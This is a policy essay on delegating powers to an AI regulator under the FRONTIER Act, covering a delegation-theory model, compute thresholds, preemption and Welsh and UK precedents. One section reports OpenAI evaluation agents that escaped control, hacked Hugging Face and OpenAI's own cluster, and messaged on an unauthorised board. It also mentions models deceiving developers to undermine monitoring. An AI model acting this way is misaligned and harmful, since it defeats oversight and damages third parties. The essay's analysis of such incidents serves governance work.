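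When standards can only tighten, a regulator's mistakes are hard to undo. If an early standard required an expensive test that turned out to measure nothing useful, companies would argue that dropping it made nobody less safe, but the regulator would have to be sure of that before agreeing. A regulator that knows it cannot easily loosen its standards may also set the first ones low, which is the opposite of what ARI wants. The blueprint limits the damage by ending the whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it. But if Congress is as slow as it was with the FTC, good standards could expire along with the bad ones.

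ARI's plan deals sensibly with a prolonged emergency, because the regulator could add the new danger to the list, write standards for it and let the order lapse. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary might do something similar by changing the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but only large developers need a framework, and the Act does not require the Under Secretary to make such a change. The Secretary could instead keep renewing the order every 90 days, which would turn a temporary power into a permanent one that applies to a single company. Congress could prevent this by requiring the Secretary to publish either a proposed rule or a request for the power to make one before renewing an order a second time.

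## When a limit on power helps: a worked model

Any limit on a regulator will block some good rules along with the bad ones. Economists study this trade-off in delegation theory. A principal (here the legislature) leaves a decision to an agent (the regulator) who knows more about the circumstances but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent to choose well, so it can only decide in advance which choices to allow.

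The economist Bengt Holmström posed the problem in the 1970s, in work published in 1984. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) reports that he proved that in a simple case the principal does best to allow every choice within a single range. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) finds that a range stays best as long as the disagreement does not vary much with the circumstances. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out more generally when a range is best, and applies the results to regulating a monopolist and to the rules of legislatures.

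### Discretion, a fixed rule and a cap

The example below is Holmström's simple case with invented numbers, so only the comparisons between them matter. A regulator decides how much testing AI developers must do before they release a model. On a scale of strictness, 0 means no testing and 1 means the heaviest testing that legislators think anyone could justify. They consider every value in between equally likely to be the right one. Only the regulator will learn the right value, but it always wants 0.2 more than that, perhaps because the public blames officials for accidents and not for delays. The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

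With full discretion, the regulator is always 0.2 too strict, and the loss is 0.2², or 0.04.

Alternatively, the legislature could write a strictness of 0.5 into the statute. The error could then be up to 0.5 in either direction, and the average squared error is (0.5³ + 0.5³)/3, or about 0.083. That is twice the average squared error under discretion, because the regulator's knowledge reduces the error by more than its bias increases it. The fixed rule would do better only if the bias were above about 0.29.

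A cap of 0.8 does better than either. When the right value is below 0.6, the regulator wants less than 0.8, so the cap has no effect and the loss is 0.04. This happens six times in ten and adds 0.024 to the average loss. When the right value is between 0.6 and 1, the regulator wants more than 0.8 but can only set 0.8. The error ranges from 0.2 too strict to 0.2 too lenient, which adds (0.2³ + 0.2³)/3, or about 0.005. The average loss is therefore about 0.029, roughly a quarter less than under discretion.

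To see why 0.8 is the best cap, write the loss for any cap *c* between 0.2 and 1:

loss = 0.04 × (*c* − 0.2) + [0.2³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3

This is lowest where 0.04 = (1 − *c*)², which gives *c* = 0.8. The same result follows without calculus, because moving the cap changes the outcome only in cases where the regulator reaches it. The best cap is therefore the rule the legislature would choose for those cases, which run from 0.6 to 1 and average 0.8. Ball and Gao give the general version of this condition and show that a more biased agent should get a lower cap.

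The cap's advantage depends on every value being equally likely. Suppose instead that the right strictness is either 0.4 or 0.9, with even odds, and the regulator wants 0.1 more. If the legislature permits only those two values, the regulator will pick the right one every time, while the best cap still leaves an average loss of 0.005. This example is adapted from *Random Cap* (Jia 2026), which uses it to show that the case for a cap depends on what the principal believes about the circumstances.

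### A danger nobody expected

Now suppose a new kind of model requires a strictness of 2, twice the most that legislators thought anyone could justify. A regulator with full discretion sets 2.2, and the loss is still 0.04. Under the cap, the regulator can set at most 0.8, so the error is 1.2 and the loss is 1.44.

If *p* is the chance of such a surprise, the cap and discretion cost the same when

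(1 − *p*) × 0.0293 + *p* × 1.44 = 0.04

The solution is a *p* of about 0.8%. If the legislature thinks a surprise of this size is more likely than that, it should prefer discretion, even though the cap is better more than 99% of the time.

A legislature that can lift the cap later will accept more risk. Suppose it lifts the cap a quarter of the way through the period the law is meant to cover, and the danger is there from the start. The loss is then 1.44 for a quarter of the time and 0.04 for the rest, an average of 0.39, and the break-even chance rises to about 3%. Only the extra wait for the power counts, because the regulator would need time to write the new rule under a broad grant too.

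The break-even chance depends heavily on the size of the bias:

| Regulator's bias | Best cap | Saving over discretion in ordinary times | Break-even chance, cap never lifted | Break-even chance, cap lifted after a quarter of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.011 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.085 | 4.5% | 16% |

Someone who thinks regulators are badly biased can therefore reasonably want a cap even if they expect quite frequent surprises. Someone who thinks the bias is small should give up the cap unless they think surprises are very unlikely.

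The break-even chances also depend on other assumptions. If the loss grew in proportion to the error instead of its square, the break-even chance with a permanent cap would be nearly 4% instead of 0.8%. A surprise that called for strictness 1.2 instead of 2 would raise it to about 8%. But the 3% figure assumes that harm builds up evenly over time. If a new model did all its damage in the first week, lifting the cap later would not help.

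With an emergency power, the legislature might not have to choose between the cap and discretion. The law could let the regulator set any strictness up to 0.8 or from 1.6 upwards, but nothing in between. In ordinary times the regulator never wants more than 1.2, which is no nearer to 1.6 than to 0.8, so it stays at 0.8. When the danger calls for 2, it sets 2.2. This does as well as the cap in ordinary times and as well as discretion in the emergency. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar design for a principal who has no idea of the odds. Their design has a default choice, then a forbidden gap, then a range of higher choices, whose limits are partly drawn at random. The gap makes the agent leave the default only when it has a strong reason.

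But the emergency power works only if the legislature has judged the regulator's bias correctly. A regulator that wanted 0.5 more than the right value would jump the gap whenever the right value was above 0.7, so it would impose emergency measures in three out of ten ordinary cases. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act carry the same risk.

### When nobody can give the odds

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of an unforeseen AI danger, so a legislature might ignore the odds and consider only the worst possible loss. He and colleagues show that no fixed limit beats full discretion on this measure when the bias is 0.5 or less. In the example above, the worst loss under discretion is 0.04. The cap of 0.8 has the same worst loss as long as the right value stays between 0 and 1, so it neither harms nor adds protection. Even their best randomised rule lowers the worst loss only to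 about 0.039, which is unlikely to persuade a legislature to set a regulator's powers at random.

If there is no upper limit to how strict a rule might need to be, a cap can fall short of what is needed by any amount. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) cites a 2013 result by Carrasco and Moreira that full delegation is best in such a setting. This is probably the closest the theory comes to supporting a broad grant of power, but it requires judging each option only by its worst case. A legislature that always did so would never limit anyone's power.

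A legislature may also not know what rules are possible. In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024), the principal can permit only options it has heard of, and the agent decides which ones to mention. With a bias of 0.2, the agent does best not to mention any option between roughly 0.63 and 0.97. The principal then permits 0.97, which it would have refused had it known about 0.8, and its loss rises from 0.029 to about 0.036. A regulator could withhold options in this way by telling Congress about light reporting duties and near-total licensing but not the moderate schemes.

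Auster and Pavoni also let the agent propose additions later, much as the holder of an extendable list can. The principal can then approve good options it had not known about, but an agent that expects a second chance has less reason to be open at the start. In the same example, the principal gains from allowing additions only if it already knows of some option within about 0.24 of the best cap. An extendable list therefore suits a legislature with independent advice better than one that hears about its options only from the regulator.

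### A regulator that is too lenient

So far the regulator has wanted too much testing, but a captured regulator would want too little. If it always prefers 0.2 less than the right value, it never wants more than 0.8 in ordinary times, so a cap of 0.8 has no effect and the loss is 0.04, the same as under full discretion. In the emergency the regulator wants 1.8, but the cap keeps the rule at 0.8 and the loss is 1.44. The cap therefore has no benefit when the regulator is lenient, and any chance of an emergency makes it a mistake.

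A floor at 0.2 helps. It stops the regulator from going lower when the right value is below 0.4, and it reduces the loss to about 0.029, the same as the cap did for the strict regulator. McGovern and colleagues find the same reversal in their more general model, where the limits move to the low end when the agent is biased toward low values. The floor also does no harm in the emergency, because the regulator can still set 1.8. It would do harm only if a surprise went the other way, such as the required tests turning out to be useless or harmful.

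Some duties in the FRONTIER Act bind large developers even if the Under Secretary writes no rules, and part of ARI's plan forbids the regulator to lower its standards. Both provisions work as a floor. Preventing the harm from capture requires a floor, so fear of capture is not a good reason to support a closed list of subjects, which only caps the regulator's power.

The FTC made many rules in a short period and then almost none for decades, so a legislature cannot count on knowing whether its regulator will be strict or lenient. In ordinary times it can impose both limits without any extra loss, because a strict regulator never wants to go below 0.2 and a lenient one never wants to go above 0.8, so each runs into only one of them. Laussel and Long (2019) recommend both a floor and a cap for a politician whose preferences voters cannot know in advance, set further apart when circumstances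 are more uncertain. Alonso, Gan and Hu find in *Robust Delegation* that doubt about the agent's preferences can justify more discretion.

Whether a limit helps therefore depends mainly on which way the regulator is biased, how likely a surprise is and how fast the legislature can widen the power. Regulators' histories provide some evidence about surprises, and the Welsh orders provide some about speed. The direction of the bias is harder to determine because it can change whenever a new government appoints new officials.

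### What the model leaves out

In the model, a rule takes effect as soon as the regulator chooses it, but real rules need evidence and reasons, and companies can challenge them in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI will plausibly advance faster than an agency can complete these steps. If a broad grant led to years of litigation, the loss would exceed 0.04, and a clearly worded list might produce a rule that survives in court sooner.

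The loss also leaves out the value of certainty to companies. Montagnes and Wolton's *Rule versus Discretion* describes conditions under which a fixed rule beats discretion even when the official is unbiased, because firms invest more if they know what the law will require. Ball and Gao describe an opposing effect, in which an official with little power has little reason to find things out. The example omits this effect because its regulator already knows the right answer, but it could be a serious drawback of tight limits on an AI regulator.

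It also makes no difference in the model who made the rule. A strictness of 0.5 is scored the same whether Parliament voted for it or an official picked it, which the House of Lords committee that objected to skeleton bills would not accept. The model also treats the legislature as representing the public without bias. Stephenson, in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, observes that elected politicians almost always differ from the majority in one direction or the other, and argues that moderate protection from them can keep an agency closer to what most people want. Tighter political control of a regulator could therefore increase its bias.

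A list of subjects is only roughly like a cap on strictness, because it can leave the regulator free to be as strict as it likes on the listed subjects and unable to act on the rest. Suppose an unlisted subject normally needs no rules. With a broad grant, a regulator with a bias of 0.2 would regulate it anyway, at a loss of 0.04 that the list prevents. But if the subject suddenly needs strictness 2, the list keeps strictness at 0 and the loss is 4. The list and the broad grant do equally well when the chance of this is 1%, or about 4% if the legislature can add the subject after a quarter of the period. These figures are close to those for the cap, but they apply to each unlisted subject separately, and a legislature cannot know how many subjects it has failed to think of.

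## Can the dangers be listed in advance?

A closed list does little harm if its drafters think of nearly every serious danger, and some lists of AI dangers are now old enough to check against events. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave three examples of what a dangerous model might do: help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 has nearly the same three headings. That same month, AI agents got out of their developer's control and hacked another company, an incident that fits two of those headings.

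The 2023 order named the right kinds of event, but only as examples. *Legal Considerations* quotes the order as introducing its headings with "such as by". The bill's list is complete, and most of the trouble comes from the numbers the bill attaches to it.

### What the bill counts as catastrophic

As with emergency orders, a catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The US House of Representatives text gives more detail on the three headings. A model's help with a weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available. Cyberattacks, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, count only if they happen without meaningful human oversight. The third heading, evading the control of a developer or user, is the broadest. It applies however the model escapes and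 whatever it does next, so it could cover methods nobody has thought of yet.

The conditions on the harm are much tighter. Suppose a model steals $1 million from each of 2,000 companies over a year. The thefts total $2 billion, but none comes near the limit on its own, so the bill would count them only if officials could treat them all as one incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the sponsors' draft of June 2026 did not require the harm to come from a single incident, although the state laws it drew on did.

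The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". A court might accept that a general kind of harm was foreseeable even if the details were not. But a danger that surprised everyone would probably not qualify the first time it appeared, and supporters of a broad grant worry most about such dangers.

The bill also omits some dangers that people already discuss, such as automated AI research and harmful manipulation, both of which ARI's blueprint lists. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in charge. Under the bill, such research would count only once it threatened a disaster under one of the three headings.

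### Two break-ins in July

The attack on Hugging Face began during tests of how well several OpenAI models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI had built only for internal use carried out most of the attack.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and published Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six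 days and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board.

The second break-in was at OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, agents got into the company's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products.

Both events fall under the bill's headings, because agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out cyberattacks that no human had directed. Neither caused harm anywhere near the bill's limits, but the definition is about what could happen. An official could argue that agents with this much access to a widely used platform might foreseeably have done far more damage. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to pass a test. The official would have a weaker case on the second break-in, which stayed inside the company.

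The bill has another list that suits these events better. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report within 72 hours: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model (even if it harms nobody), and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to undermine monitoring.

| Event | Catastrophic risk under the bill? | Reportable under the bill? |
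| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Only if much worse harm was foreseeable | Very probably, as loss of control |
| Break-in at OpenAI's own cluster | Same test, harder to meet | Very probably, as loss of control |
| Agents' unauthorised messages and internet use in May | Probably not | Arguable, because the bill does not define "loss of control" |
| Any of these by a model below the computing threshold | No | No |

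The date in the third row matters because the 72 hours run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and it announced this the next day, well within the limit. But in late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. If that was a loss of control, and if the team's knowledge counts as the company's, the report was due about six weeks before the attack.

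The regulator would have learned of the danger from such a report but had little power to respond. Under its listed powers, it could issue an emergency order only if a catastrophic risk were imminent, so it might have had to wait for the danger to get worse. The Under Secretary could have proposed stricter minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but the rule would have had to go through notice and comment and probably would not have taken effect by July.

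California's experience was similar. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, did not cover the hack, as Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). This is probably because the state laws count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. In June, before the hack, the Future of Privacy Forum noted this as a difference between the state laws and the federal draft. Scott Wiener, who had written a broader bill that the governor vetoed, calls the narrowing a mistake. In August OpenAI itself said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

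This is decent evidence that legislators can name broad kinds of danger several years ahead, but the case is an easy one, because people had worried about AI systems that hack or escape long before 2023. The European Commission's review looked at thousands of incidents instead of two famous ones, and found emotional-support chatbots that mostly did not fit any listed use.

### A threshold that officials can only raise

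The bill's duties apply only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. OpenAI describes the model behind the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, but this does not show whether the model passed that threshold. If it did not, the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

The Under Secretary may raise this coverage threshold but not lower it, so the regulator can only shrink the bill's coverage. More models might still pass 10²⁶ as companies buy more computing power, but no official could extend the bill to a dangerous model below the threshold. This looks like a mistake, because the bill requires officials to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting the number, and greater efficiency is a reason to lower it. Yet the review that the bill requires every two years covers only whether to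 increase it.

Supporters of the one-way rule can argue that it protects small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, praises the bill for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the forefront of AI, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But separate thresholds for company size already provide much of that protection. Only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish and follow a safety framework. Outside verification is required only from $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A lower computing threshold would expose a small company to incident reports, a public report on each new model and possible emergency orders, but not to the most expensive duties.

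The one-way rule looks worse since Anthropic disclosed some training figures on 4 December 2026. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The bill counts reinforcement learning too, so by its measure most of the year's models from a leading developer would not be frontier models.

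Anthropic as a company might still be covered. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, noted that the statement doesn't rule out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more. Training one frontier model makes a company a frontier developer. But its safety framework only has to cover its frontier models, so federal rules could apply to the company's largest model and not to a slightly smaller one.

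Developers may also be able to avoid the threshold. The text counts the computing used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but it does not mention the computing used to train a larger model whose outputs helped train a smaller one. A developer could train an expensive model that it never releases, then use its outputs to train a cheaper one that stays under the threshold. The emergency power covers models trained this way, but only after the Secretary has issued an order against the larger model.

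### How fast 10²⁶ goes out of date

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computing needed after *t* years to match a model that first took 10²⁶ operations is

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

Matching the original model would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, which is less than 3% of the bill's threshold. A model just under the threshold after two years would be as capable as one that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations at the start.

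The bill's reviews may be two years apart, and in that time the number could become 36 times too high. A power to lower it would help only if officials could use it faster than that. Under the bill, any increase must wait at least 180 days after publication. If a reduction had to wait as long, the computing needed would fall to about two-fifths of its starting level in the meantime.

The sixfold figure is an average, and gains may differ between small and large models or between writing software and designing a virus. At a threefold rate, the computing needed would fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, which still leaves a large gap. The rate may also change over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model ability rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. That index mixes the effects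 of better algorithms with those of more computing, so it cannot confirm Ho's figure, but the faster rise is a reason not to assume that past rates will continue.

Congress could write a statute that automatically divides the threshold by six every January. If progress slowed, the law would soon cover models that posed no threat. It might do so even if progress continued, because a hacking ability that is alarming in 2026 could be much less dangerous once companies have used similar models to repair their software. A fixed number and a fixed schedule both require legislators to predict how quickly AI will improve.

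### Other ways to draw the line

*Legal Considerations* compares several earlier laws and bills that tried to deal with this problem. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, appears in the table twice because its drafters changed the test.

| Law or bill | Computing test | Could a model below the number count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 (since revoked) | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Only if the Commerce Department changed the technical conditions |
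| SB 1047, May 2024 | Over 10²⁶ | Yes, if it should perform as well as a 10²⁶ model of 2024 |
| SB 1047, final version | Over 10²⁶ and over $100 million in computing costs | Only if a state agency lowered the number, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | Yes, if the Commission finds equivalent capabilities |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ | No |

The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 addressed drift most directly. It would also have covered a model that used less computing if its developer could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Most of the Claude models that the FRONTIER Act would miss would presumably have met that test. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the test with a minimum cost of $100 million. The concern had shifted from missing capable models that used less computing to covering models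 that had become cheap. The agency could have changed the computing threshold, but changing the minimum cost would have required a new statute.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and a model above it is only presumed to be in the stricter class. The Commission can also put a model in that class because of its abilities, after considering factors such as its benchmark results, the size and quality of its training data and its number of users. The Commission can amend the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be in the EU's stricter class by default but outside the FRONTIER Act.

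Computing thresholds are rightly popular because a developer can estimate the computing before training starts, and an official can check it afterwards without arguing about what a model is able to do. If the law tested ability instead, a small company might train a model in good faith and find out only later that the law applies. The EU uses the number for the easy cases and judgement for the rest. That gives officials some discretion over who the law covers, though not over what it requires, which seems justified because it keeps dangerous models within the law's scope.

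Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that it would probably not cover a model built to design proteins or viruses, whatever its size, because it covers only models designed for "generality of output". The bill lists biological weapons first among its dangers, and specialised biological models are one of the kinds most likely to cause that danger. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size, but the bill has no such threshold.

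### Fentanyl, one molecule at a time

People can get round a list of dangers by creating one that is not on it, as chemists did under American drug law. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists drugs by name, and officials can add to the list without a new statute. Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, was on it from the start. Chemists who wanted to sell something similar changed the molecule slightly to make an unlisted drug. When the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) added that drug to the list, the chemists changed the molecule again.

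Congress tried general wording in 1986, with a law that lets courts treat a drug as listed if it is "substantially similar" to a listed drug and the seller intends people to consume it. This closed part of the gap, but prosecutors had to prove similarity case by case, often against a defence expert who disagreed. In February 2018 the DEA issued a temporary emergency order listing, as a class, all compounds that differ from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways. Congress extended the order several times and made the listing permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025.

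Listing a class removed the incentive to make small changes to the molecule, but some scientists objected that it strictly controlled untested compounds, a few of which might be harmless or even useful as medicines. It also did not cover unrelated drugs. Nitazenes, a different family of synthetic opioids, began to appear in the American drug supply at about the time the class was still temporary, and the DEA went back to individual listings for them.

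A class of dangerous AI models would be harder to define than a class of drugs. Chemists can compare a new molecule with fentanyl on paper, but officials would have to test a model because its weights do not show what it can do. AI developers have less reason to dodge a list than drug dealers, who may go to prison for selling what is on it. Even if no company tries to avoid the law, though, models will drop below a computing threshold because developers want to save money by using less computing.

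### Who covers what the list leaves out

A gap in one body's powers is less serious if another body can act. When the Welsh list left something out, as it did with milk, the UK Parliament could still legislate on it, because the Act of 2006 preserved Parliament's power to make laws for Wales.

Congress would keep the same power over AI, but it has trouble passing AI bills of any kind, and states have passed their own laws instead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. These are very close to the areas where states have already legislated.

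The June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. The July bill narrows the subjects and drops the time limit. It also doesn't explain the word "new", so companies and states could argue over whether the word protects existing laws or only spares duties that repeat the federal ones.

States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children and set terms for what their own agencies buy. They could perhaps also require developers to isolate models properly during tests, since isolation is not disclosure, auditing or reporting. A company would probably contest this requirement, citing a clause that lets states regulate the use of AI only if they put no duties on developers over training and evaluation.

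The most serious problem is that the bill regulates frontier models but restricts state laws about AI models in general. Its limits on state incident-reporting laws cover incidents involving any "AI model", whatever its size. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations escaped its developer's control, the developer would have no federal duty under the bill to report it, and California could not require a report. The limits on state disclosure and auditing laws are less clear. They refer to "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks from frontier models, so a court could decide that states remain free to regulate smaller ones.

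The bill's defenders want to spare companies a patchwork of 50 different laws, and a developer that has to file one kind of report in California and another in New York has a reasonable complaint. But a company cannot face conflicting rules about a model that the federal rules do not cover. Congress could fix this in one sentence by blocking state duties only for models that the federal Act covers. If the threshold then went out of date, states could write their own rules for the models that had fallen below it, and developers would have a reason to ask Congress to bring those models back under federal law.

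## How long does it take to add a power, and who can block it?

A gap in a regulator's list matters less if someone can fill it quickly. In the worked model, a legislature that could lift its cap a quarter of the way through the period could accept about four times the risk of a surprise. The Welsh Assembly and Britain's financial regulator both depended on others to add to their lists, and most of the delay came before any proposal reached a vote in Parliament.

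### From nine months to thirty-two

The table covers seven of the 15 Welsh orders. The Wales Office lists the dates on which the monarch made them. Most of the starting dates come from *Time for a Proper Parliament?*, a submission by Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party that then shared power with Labour in Cardiff. The starting date for the school governance order is in the Wales Office's *The proposed National Assembly for Wales (Legislative Competence)(Education) Order 2010* (2009).

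| Order | Announced or proposed | Made | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School governance | 14 July 2009 | 12 April 2010 | 9 |
| Additional learning needs | June 2007 | 9 April 2008 | 10 |
| Red meat | July 2008 | 8 July 2009 | 12 |
| Mental health | 18 February 2008 | 10 February 2010 | 24 |
| Fire sprinklers | 20 February 2008 | 12 April 2010 | 26 |
| Environment | 6 June 2007 | 10 February 2010 | 32 |
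| Welsh language | 6 June 2007 | 10 February 2010 | 32 |

How long an order took depends on the starting date used. The table counts the red meat order from July 2008, when the First Minister announced it. Plaid Cymru gives 22 September 2008 as the start, which would cut the total to nine and a half months. An order on support for carers took 11 months from December 2008, when it went to Westminster, not counting the earlier work on it.

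An order only gave the Assembly permission to start on a law. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, expected the law itself to take another five to ten months. It compared the mental health order with the Scottish Act that had inspired it. The Scottish Parliament already had power over mental health, and its bill became law seven months after it was introduced in September 2002. The Welsh order alone took two years and covered much less. The comparison makes Scotland look somewhat faster than it was, because the seven months exclude the time ministers spent preparing the bill. But the Assembly also had to prepare its own law after it got the power.

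### Two years in Whitehall

Hywel Williams, a Plaid Cymru MP, counted 27 steps in making one of these orders. A House of Lords committee counted ten, and two academics in Cardiff counted six main stages. These totals are a poor guide to speed, since several of Williams's steps are a single letter or vote. In his second step, the Welsh government negotiates with UK departments in Whitehall, which took two years for the Environment order.

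Welsh ministers published that order before UK departments had agreed to it. An Assembly committee reported on it in November 2007, and then the public heard almost nothing until 2009. The ministers promised the Welsh language order on the same day in June 2007 but published no text until February 2009, by which time the UK government had approved one. The monarch made both orders on the same day, so neither approach was clearly quicker, but publishing early let people see that an order was delayed.

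The width of an order seems to have mattered more. The First Minister told the All Wales Convention (2009) that one or two departments could probably deal with a narrow order, while many more had to examine a wide one in detail. The Environment order covered waste, pollution and nuisances, which overlapped with the work of ministers across Whitehall. Negotiations with them also made the order more complicated. According to the First Minister, much of the detail about what the Assembly could not do came from those negotiations.

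Plaid Cymru blamed the Secretary of State for Wales and Welsh MPs, saying they disliked what the Assembly might do with its new powers. Plaid was not neutral, but the Convention also noted that the UK government tended to feel "more comfortable with retaining power".

Parliament's Welsh Affairs Committee complained in its *Evidence to the National Assembly for Wales Constitutional Affairs Committee*, which its chair submitted in March 2010, that its MPs had no access to the substance of the negotiations. Nobody told them what the sticking points were or why an order was late, and they could not plan their work because they did not know when the next order would arrive.

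The Act gave the Secretary of State 60 days to refer an order to Parliament or refuse in writing with reasons, but the 60 days began only once the Assembly had approved a final draft. The Institute of Welsh Affairs misunderstood this in 2009, when it wrote that the Secretary of State was required to do one or the other with the Environment order and had done neither. The 60 days had not yet begun. The rule also made delay easier than refusal, because a department could keep negotiating without having to explain why. The Wales Office's review of the Act mentions no formal refusals.

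A committee without a veto could stop an order too. Welsh ministers announced an order on affordable housing in June 2007. The draft that reached Parliament required a minister's consent before the Assembly could abolish the Right to Buy, which lets tenants of public housing buy their homes. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks whether such orders are lawful, doubted that the draft was lawful because it let a minister decide part of what the Assembly could do. The UK government disagreed but dropped that version of the draft. The Assembly gained power over the sale of social housing in July 2010, three years after the announcement.

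### Two verdicts

In January 2010 the chair of the Welsh Affairs Committee called the process "an effective system for the transfer of powers to Wales", according to the committee's *Whitehall delays hamper new Welsh Assembly powers, say MPs* (2010). The committee thought that both sides had learned from early mistakes and that drafting had improved. It complained mainly about orders "disappearing into the black hole of Whitehall".

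The All Wales Convention had reported two months earlier and preferred Part 4, the broad list awaiting a referendum, because it would be more efficient and much clearer. By July 2009 the Welsh government had completed four of the 11 orders it had proposed. Individual members and a committee had proposed ten more, none of which had been completed. Welsh officials were spending £1.98 million of staff time a year on acquiring powers through orders and UK Acts. The Convention did not expect Part 4 to save that money, but the same staff could have been drafting laws instead.

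It also pointed out a problem that improving the procedure would not fix. A law on climate change might touch transport, energy, farming and building standards, and the Assembly would have needed at least six orders before it could propose it. If one order turned out slightly too narrow, the Assembly would have had to request another.

Both bodies had an interest in the answer, because the committee played a large part in the process it was judging, and the government that set up the Convention had promised to pursue a successful referendum. The MPs asked whether the process moved powers to Cardiff with proper checks, which it did, while the Convention asked whether Wales needed such a process at all. By March 2010 the committee itself had doubts about small orders, and suggested handing over all the remaining powers in education at once, with clear exceptions.

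Reporting on 15 proposed orders in under three years roughly doubled the committee's workload. Some people, including the business lobby CBI Wales, thought the extra scrutiny was worth it. A legislature that wants to examine every addition to an AI regulator's list should expect a similar burden, and would need members and staff with time for the work.

On 9 February 2010, the day before the monarch made the Environment order, the Assembly voted 53 to 0 to ask for a referendum on Part 4. The broad list came into force on 5 May 2011. Transferring power over all 20 areas took less than 15 months from the vote, including the referendum, or under half the time the Environment order took. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Convention had already done two years of preparatory work. But Parliament had agreed most of the wording in 2006, and the two governments had much less left to negotiate.

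### Buy now, pay later

British financial regulation also works from a list. A firm needs authorisation for any activity in the Regulated Activities Order 2001, and the Treasury can add an activity by a further order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the firms, cannot add one itself.

Buy-now-pay-later credit, which lets shoppers take goods home and pay in interest-free instalments, was outside the list when it became popular. In February 2021 the Woolard Review, an inquiry into consumer credit, said that this kind of lending urgently needed regulation. The government agreed the same day, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, and within six weeks had proposed amending a bill to give itself the legal power to act.

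| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2021 | The government promises to regulate |
| 6 January 2022 | First consultation closes |
| April 2023 | Consultation on draft legislation closes |
| October 2024 | A new government consults again |
| 19 May 2025 | The Treasury lays a draft order before Parliament |
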